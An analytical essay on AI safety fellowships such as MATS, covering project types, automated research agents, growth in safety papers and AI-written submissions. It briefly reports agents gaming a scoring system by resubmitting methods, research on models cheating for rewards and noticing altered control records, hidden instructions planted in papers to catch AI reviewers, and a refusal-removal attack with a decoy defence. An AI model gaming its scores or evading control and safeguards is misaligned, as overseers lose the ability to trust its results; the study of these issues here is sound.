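Fellows may be doing the same kinds of work as other safety researchers. The fairest comparison is with safety papers at the large machine learning conferences, which publish little policy work, so the MATS cohort's ten policy projects are left out here. Of the remaining 61 technical projects, 56 (92%) are experiments or software and five (8%) are theory.

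*How much of ML research is about AI safety?* identifies 2,328 safety papers that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS accepted between 2019 and 2026, and readers can search them all. A direct test would be to sort a random sample of 200 into the same groups, which would be enough to detect a difference of about eight percentage points from the MATS cohort. The fellows would be clearly more experimental than the field if 80% of the conference papers were experiments, but would look typical if the share were 90%.

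Even if fellowship papers relied on quick experiments as often as other papers in the field, deadlines could still be a cause. Doctoral students and academics also need papers by fixed dates, and conferences have annual deadlines. The same pressure could be pushing the whole field towards quick work, in which case making fellowships longer would remove only one source of it.

### What beginners learn from quick feedback

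Quick experiments may be the best way to train someone, even if they are worth less to the field. A fellow who completes five small projects in a year finds out whether five ideas were good, while a single deep project may take the whole year to test one.

In Neel Nanda's training for the winter 2023–24 cohort, participants watched him do research live and did much of their programming in pairs. A two-week sprint then largely decided who joined the main programme. Selecting people this way assumes that two weeks is long enough for a beginner to show promise.

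Rocket and colleagues' scale for research taste helps to explain why. A researcher who scores 3 out of 10 is often unsure when to abandon a direction, while one who scores 8 can usually find and pursue good directions alone. Researchers need to try ideas and get some wrong to move up the scale. Fellows in the winter cohort estimated that their own taste had improved by 1.35 points on average over the ten weeks, their technical skill by 1.53 and their knowledge of the field by 1.93. There was no group with longer projects to compare them with.

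Kosoy, Ngo and the other mentors who give fellows theoretical problems have evidently chosen differently. The argument for their choice is that fellows who have only worked on problems with quick answers may never learn to stay with a hard one, or may come to see quick answers as a sign of a good question. MATS's organisers accept a version of this argument, since they support some speculative research in case the main approaches fail.

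A fellow can also do a quick project first and then a deep one. In the invented example, ten weeks on the quick project and a 26-week extension on the deep one are worth 0.8 + 2.3, or 3.1 units. That is only slightly less than the 3.4 from spending all 36 weeks on the deep project, and the fellow has something to show when applying for the extension. This order seems sensible for most beginners, but it works only if they are willing to start something new in the extension, and most MATS fellows use it to finish what they have begun.

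### Agents that run short experiments

AI agents, models that can run code and carry out long tasks on their own, can now do many short experiments much more cheaply than a fellow. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested this in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* on ten known problems, including sycophancy, deception and making up facts. Chen Yueh-Han was an Anthropic fellow, and is apparently the Chen in MATS's summer 2025 cohort who studied whether models can control their written reasoning.

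For each problem, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the earlier research, proposed a way to retrain a small model, trained it for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and sent the model to a separate program for scoring. It then read the other agents' results and tried again. The agents produced 1,601 methods in all.

The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

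share = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

If a model's score rises from 0.6 to 0.8, the method has closed half the gap to a perfect 1. The researchers combined the results of each problem's tests with a geometric mean, which multiplies the shares of the gap closed. A method that closed half the gap on two tests and did nothing on a third would therefore score zero, so the agents had to improve on every test. The researchers also rejected methods that significantly worsened the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

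For comparison, 28 safety researchers with an average of 2.5 years in the field were asked to spend up to eight hours each on an idea for fixing one of the problems. They covered seven of the ten problems, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. The agents' methods also worked on an unseen test and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

The comparison was unfair to the humans in several ways. They couldn't test and revise their ideas, whereas the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts, a selection that favours lucky scores as well as good methods. On three of the seven problems, no human idea both passed the ability check and improved every test, so the agents had little to beat. Chen and colleagues say they don't regard it as a direct comparison. But an agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the graphics processors,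 while the researchers received $150 an hour.

Starting from a researcher's idea did not help the agents either. Thirty such runs did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. This raises doubts about programmes whose mentors supply the ideas, but the agents in both groups had already read the same survey of earlier research. The result suggests that one more suggestion adds little on a well-studied problem, but it doesn't show whether the same is true of problems that nobody has studied.

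### Where agents still fail

Agents did much worse on open questions. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two NeurIPS submissions that had not yet been published. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other about detecting when a model that works with tables is given unfamiliar data. The agents had six days, $3,000 for running the AI model and further credit for experiments. The papers' authors then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

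The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the 11 colleagues who made a prediction beforehand had expected them to get stuck on technical errors. But the authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents started with ideas that resembled the authors' own early approaches, then dropped them after small, weak tests and wrote up negative results instead. David Africa, one of the reviewers, said that the agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".

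The agents behaved much as fellows do according to the time-limit argument, but they weren't short of time. The agent on the persona question had planned 42 hours of exploration and chose a direction after five. Both agents left more than half of their $3,000 unspent. Their automated reviewer never accepted a draft, and they responded by adding qualifications to the papers. Poor judgement can evidently produce unambitious work even without time pressure, so giving a weak researcher a longer programme may achieve little.

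Kirgis and colleagues found similar failures when they repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but the evidence still covers only two questions. The reviewers had their own answers to the same questions and knew that an AI had written the papers. Some members of the team are also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. The researchers planned to repeat the work with stronger models, and the result may not hold for long.

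### What a short human project is still worth

A fellow's quick result has less counterfactual value if a cheap agent would soon have produced it anyway. In the invented example, if the chance of that is above 37.5%, the quick project's expected value falls from 0.8 units to below the deep project's 0.5, even in a ten-week programme. Agents could also do the engineering for slow projects. If they halved the time that both kinds of work take, fellows could do in ten weeks what used to take twenty, and the two kinds of project would be about level at 1.6 units each.

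AI agents could most easily automate projects that look for a better fix to a known problem with an established test. For example, two fellows in the summer 2025 cohort studied how changing the instructions used in training can stop a model from cheating to earn rewards. An agent with a good measure of cheating could now try hundreds of such changes in a couple of days.

Chen and colleagues concede that agents have no measure to improve on when a failure is too new or too rare to have a test. They suggest people should choose or build the tests and refine the methods agents find. Fellows already do much of this work. The 2025 cohort produced ImpossibleBench, which measures how often models cheat on programming tasks, and Petri, which lets a researcher check a suspicion about a model's behaviour in 10 to 20 minutes. Chen's team used Petri to check its agents' methods.

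Finding a failure that nobody has thought to test for is also still a good use of a fellow's ten weeks. Researchers discovered emergent misalignment by accident, and asking a model trained on insecure code about marriage would not have helped a system that only tried to raise an existing score.

People also have to check the agents' work. Chen's team caught agents cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance. That was easy to detect because the scoring rules were clear. Geoffrey Irving, one of the researchers who proposed AI debate, and three co-authors are more worried about research without such rules. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), they argue that agents could make systematic mistakes that neither people nor other agents notice, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. Researchers would then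 be confident that an unsafe system was safe.

Fellows who had an agent run their experiments would see more results in ten weeks and so get more of the quick feedback that helps beginners, but they would write less code and might not notice when an experiment was flawed. MATS has long screened applicants for programming ability. In winter 2023–24, 40% of the fellows it accepted had a perfect score on a coding test, compared with 15% of applicants. The agents in Kirgis's study would presumably have done well on such a test too, but they lacked the judgement to see that a project was making no progress.

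## What the volume of fellowship papers does to the literature

AI agents are reducing the resources needed to run experiments, and the safety literature is already growing fast. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* identifies 2,328 safety papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, nine in ten of them from 2024 or later.

| Year | Safety papers | Safety papers as a share of the total | Total papers accepted |
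|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 26 | 0.7% | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 31 | 0.7% | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 48 | 1.0% | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% | 12,249 |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 999 | 8.3% | 11,979 |

The growth of the conferences explains little of the rise. They accepted 1.9 times as many papers in 2025 as in 2023, but 7.4 times as many on safety. The 2026 count doesn't yet include NeurIPS, whose October newsletter gives no main-track total (NeurIPS, 2026). If NeurIPS accepted as many papers as last year and 8.3% of them were about safety, the conferences' total for 2026 would be about 1,440 safety papers.

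The researchers used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to classify the papers from their titles and abstracts, and did not read the papers themselves. The model put each paper in one of four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. It then assigned each safety paper to one of 17 subjects. The researchers revised its instructions until the results fitted their criteria, and published its reasoning for every paper. They admit that the boundary between safety and neighbouring fields is fuzzy, and they give no error rate.

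Even a small error rate could matter, because most papers are not about safety. If the model had mislabelled 1% of the other 10,980 papers in 2026, about 110 of the 999 would be mistakes. The 2019 figure suggests the true rate is lower. Even if all nine safety papers from that year were errors, the rate would be 0.3%, which would account for only 37 papers in 2026. The rate may have risen, as many more ordinary papers now discuss the behaviour of language models, but the rise would have to be enormous to produce a tenfold increase.

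### How many come from fellowships

The same project credited MATS with 48 papers, more than any other organisation and about 2% of the roughly 2,300 safety papers whose full text the researchers could obtain. They searched each paper's first page and acknowledgements for the names of safety organisations and funders, then used a language model to check each match and pick the main organisation behind the paper. They credited a fellowship even when only the acknowledgements mentioned it. No published measurement appears to cover all the fellowships together.

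They also found that in 2026, 150 of the 954 papers they could search (16%) had a link to at least one organisation or funder on their list. They think they missed about a tenth of such links, which would raise the share to 17%. Fellowship papers can't make up a larger share than that unless the list leaves out important programmes.

A rough estimate for a single year is possible from the programmes' own figures:

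| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| MATS papers | 90 | 140 |
| Anthropic fellows' papers | 20 | 50 |
| SPAR papers | 50 | 105 |
| Total, less 10% for papers that two programmes share | 144 | 266 |
| Share that a main track accepts | 25% | 50% |
| Main-track papers | 36 | 133 |
| Share of 1,440 safety papers | 2.5% | 9% |

The low figure for MATS comes from its publication total, which rose from over 150 to over 215 in roughly nine months. The high figure extends the recent pace on MATS's research page, which lists nine papers dated between 14 September and 7 October. Another 11 entries have future dates, so this pace is unreliable. Anthropic's figures imply that about 130 fellows have published since early 2025. The low estimate assumes four fellows per paper, and the high one assumes 1.6, the average for eight recent MATS papers. SPAR offered about 210 projects in its last two known rounds.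 The low estimate assumes that a quarter of them led to a paper, and the high one assumes that half did.

The acceptance shares are also guesses. The 48 MATS papers in the conference count are 22% of the 215 that MATS claims, which supports the low figure. The high figure comes from MATS's 2025 alumni survey, in which about half of those with any publication reported one at a top conference. Successful alumni were more likely to respond, and SPAR has never given evidence for its claim about how many projects lead to papers, so the true share is probably in the lower half of the range.

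Fellowships are therefore not the main cause of the growth. Without fellowship papers, which make up 9% of the total, the 2026 count would still be about 910 before NeurIPS. The share of safety papers linked to the wider group of safety organisations and funders has fallen from five of nine in 2019 to fewer than one in six in 2026.

Fellows may have much more influence on small subjects, where a handful of them could write most of the conference papers. In eight years, the three conferences accepted only nine papers on AI control (ways to use a model safely even if it is working against its developers) and five on model organisms. Yet oversight and control was the largest track in MATS's summer 2025 cohort. Perhaps few of the fellows' control papers reach a conference's main track, or perhaps the language model classified them as scalable oversight, which has 164 papers. Fellows' share is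 probably higher among preprints and forum posts, which nobody has counted.

### Reviewers and readers

More submissions mean more work for reviewers, who may then read less carefully. In 2025, NeurIPS had 21,921 technical reviewers and 1,985 area chairs for 21,575 submissions, or about 11 papers per area chair. ICLR's reviewers wrote more than 76,000 reviews for this year's conference, according to Kommersant's *Кнут, пряник и галлюцинации*, or nearly four per submission. At that rate, each NeurIPS reviewer would have had to write about four reviews.

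Fellows add very little to this load. If they finish 266 papers a year, the high estimate, and submit each one twice, that makes 532 submissions, less than 1% of the 65,761 that the three conferences received in their latest complete rounds. Their papers could be a heavier load in a specialised subject, where few people are qualified to review, but nobody has measured that.

Tired reviewers can also use a language model to write their reviews. The organisers of ICML 2026 hid instructions in the papers they sent out that made an AI system insert particular phrases into its review. They caught about 2% of authors using AI to review where the rules banned it, and rejected those authors' own papers, according to Semafor's *AI conference rejects papers over AI use*. Semafor also reports that another AI conference found in 2025 that 21% of its reviews were probably AI-generated. Fellows learn less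 from such reviews, whether or not their papers are accepted.

Readers face a bigger change than reviewers. At half an hour a paper, skimming every safety paper from the three conferences would have taken 50 hours in 2023. This year it would take about 720 hours, or 18 working weeks. Most researchers therefore depend on someone else's selection. Paper Digest's *ICML 2026 Papers & Highlights* (2026), for example, lists 500 papers that an algorithm picked from more than 6,500. A careful null result by an unknown fellow is unlikely to be selected this way.

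### Repeated work, small models and untested claims

Groups sometimes do the same project without knowing it, as when Apollo Research and an AI Safety Camp team both tested probes for deception. The known cases are anecdotes, and nobody has counted how often this happens.

Researchers can also split one subject across several papers. The MATS fellows Tom Kimpson and Emlyn Graham wrote two papers with Mauricio Baker on checking compliance with an AI treaty by measuring a data centre's electricity use. MATS dates the papers two weeks apart. In one, they conclude that power measurements alone limit hidden computing only weakly, because an operator could hide computation worth at least 41% of the machines' declared capacity. In the other, they conclude that a modest power meter is enough to make hidden training detectable and expensive. In that paper's simulations, the best evasion strategy hid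 training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but the method still caught at least 87% of such runs over a day.

The conclusions are compatible, because the first paper examines how much computing took place and the second examines whether that computing has the regular rhythm of training. But someone who read only one could get the wrong idea of whether power meters would work.

The evidence on weak baselines is better. A baseline is the simpler method that a new one has to beat. Sparse autoencoders looked useful until MATS fellows compared them with well-built probes. That case shows that early fellowship papers can oversell a method, but not that fellows do so more often than other researchers.

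Small models are cheaper to study, so a fellow with a limited budget may test only those. Six of the 20 newest entries on MATS's research page give a model's size in the abstract, and in five of them the largest has at most 32 billion parameters. The choice of models can change a study's conclusion. Joachim Schaeffer, Alexander Panfilov and their co-authors tested whether models notice when a control system has altered a record of their actions, and found that awareness rose sharply in the newest models. Given an altered and an unaltered essay-writing record, GPT-6 Astra would tell them apart about 90% of the time, compared with 77% for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5. A study of only older models would have made control look safer than it is.

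Fellows don't always use small models or only a few. The same study covered 13 models, and four other recent MATS papers each tested between 10 and 18. Anyone who can pay for access can test the strongest models, at least when the tests don't require looking inside them.

No fellowship programme reports how many of its results anyone has tried to reproduce, so it is hard to say how many claims remain unchecked. Other groups quickly replicated the famous findings, such as emergent misalignment, and found limits to them, but a typical paper has no such follow-up.

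### Papers that AI wrote

Language models can now produce a plausible paper in hours, which gives conferences a new reason to worry about the volume of submissions. The best evidence comes from the NeurIPS 2026 track for position papers. NeurIPS ran a detector from the company Pangram on the track's 969 submissions, and it classified every passage of 273 papers (28.2%) as AI-generated.

A score of 100% means that the detector found AI text in every passage, not that AI wrote every word. Tests inside and outside the company put its false positive rate below 0.1%, so chance errors should account for about one of the 969. NeurIPS decided to reject 178 submissions without review. It asked for evidence that people had contributed substantially to another 123, and warned that it might reject those too.

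The detector flagged only 1% of papers accepted at ICLR 2026. This comparison exaggerates the difference between the conferences, because ICLR's reviewers had already rejected most weak papers and position papers need no experiments. The problem still seems worst in papers that are mostly prose. Fellows who write about policy are more likely to publish such papers than fellows who run experiments. Nobody appears to have run a detector on a set of fellowship papers.

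AI systems can also invent references. Semafor mentions a conference whose papers contained hundreds of apparently fabricated citations, and Kommersant reports that ICLR's organisers had to check papers for them on a large scale this year.

### What conferences, arXiv and programmes have done

Several conferences now require authors to disclose how they used AI. ICLR introduced new rules on this for 2026. FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, began asking for a statement on the use of generative AI in 2026, when it received a record 985 full papers, 21% more than the year before. It also let authors revise and resubmit a paper within the same process instead of submitting it elsewhere.

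NeurIPS is studying how reviewers use language models and how this affects their reviews. It invited 1,021 people to review workshop proposals and recruited 353. It also limited each workshop to eight organisers and each organiser to two proposals. The programme chairs of NeurIPS, ICLR, ICML and two other conferences will meet in December at a workshop called AI-Native Academia to discuss how to redesign the conferences.

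arXiv changed its rules in October 2025. Its computer science section now takes survey and position papers only after a journal or conference has accepted them through peer review, because language models had made such papers quick to write. A fellow can still post an experimental paper at once. One who has written an argument about AI policy may have to wait months or put it on a forum instead.

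As far as is known, the fellowships have not published limits on the number of papers or rules on AI-written ones, but some restrict which projects start. For its winter 2025 cohort, MATS had 87 prospective mentors, who wanted 223 fellows in total, and it accepted about 40 mentors and 80 fellows. It set up an advisory board to choose the mentors, reduced the share of interpretability work and added more work on testing and controlling models. According to MATS's *Summer 2025*, 115 mentors applied for the next cohort, which had 57 mentors. Such selection can raise the average quality of projects, but MATS has kept increasing the number of places.

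### How more papers can help

A larger literature has room for work that checks earlier results. NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* announces an official track this year for attempts to repeat published results, run as an experiment with the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge. The challenge began as workshops and held its first in-person conference in 2025, according to NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026*. Replication suits a short fellowship because the question, method and expected result are known before it starts. There is no public count of how many fellows attempt replications.

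At least four of the 20 newest entries on MATS's page test or correct an earlier claim. In one, Pierre Beckmann and two co-authors re-examined TaxiGPT, a model trained on random routes through Manhattan. Other researchers had taken its navigation errors as evidence that it had no coherent map. Beckmann's team looked inside the model and found that it represents streets and intersections and tracks its position. Its errors arise when overlapping representations of different intersections interfere with each other.

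Peter Nutter, Dani Roytburg and their co-authors found that training a finished model on invented documents, a common shortcut for changing what it believes, also makes it treat unrelated fictional things as real. They instead trained an earlier version of the model and transferred the change to the finished one, which reduced this side effect by more than half on average. The finding is useful to other fellows because the shortcut is a standard way to build model organisms.

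Shared tools can make later papers easier to produce and compare. *AuditBench* provides 56 models with hidden flaws, such as secret political loyalties, for testing ways to find such flaws. *AuditBench* found that some methods that worked well alone did not help an AI agent investigating the models. *ORBIT* is an open-source framework for testing groups of AI agents. In its tests, one type of defence cut the success rate of attacks through a compromised agent by 60 percentage points on a coding task, but gave no measurable protection against colluding agents. A team that had built its own test for only the first kind of attack would have missed this weakness.

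However, six of the 20 entries introduce a benchmark or test framework, and these compete for the same researchers' attention. Previous MATS benchmarks have received from one to several hundred citations, so many of the new ones may have few users.

### What to check in a fellowship paper

A reader without time to repeat an experiment can still check four things, often from the abstract: whether the researchers compared their method with a strong and simple alternative; how many models they tested, and whether any resemble the ones people use; whether they released code or data; and whether they limited their main claim.

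The table applies these checks to the abstracts of four recent MATS papers. A paper may release code without mentioning it in the abstract.

| Subject of the paper | Comparison | Models | Code or data | Limit on the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting a model's refusals from tampering | Defences that need extra training | Six families | Not mentioned | Slightly worse than a trained defence in the worst case |
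| Predicting misbehaviour from training data | Direct prompting, a fine-tuned model and a simple forecaster | 17 | Not mentioned | Benefit in open conversation is unclear |
| Rewarding misbehaviour after character training | The same model without character training | One | Not mentioned | None |
| Defending groups of agents (*ORBIT*) | Four defences against four threats | Not stated | Open source | No defence worked against every attack |

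The paper on refusals by MATS fellow Aashiq Muhamed and two co-authors shows why the comparison and the limit matter. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but an attacker with a copy of an open model can find the internal direction behind refusal and remove it. The team's method plants a decoy for the attacker to remove instead. With this defense, fewer than 10% of harmful requests succeeded under the standard attack.

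An attacker who adapted to the defence had a worst-case success rate of 65% on one Llama model, compared with 58% against a defence that needed extra training. The method's main advantage is its cost, which was 30 to 450 times lower. A reader who saw only the 10% figure would think the decoy had nearly solved the problem.
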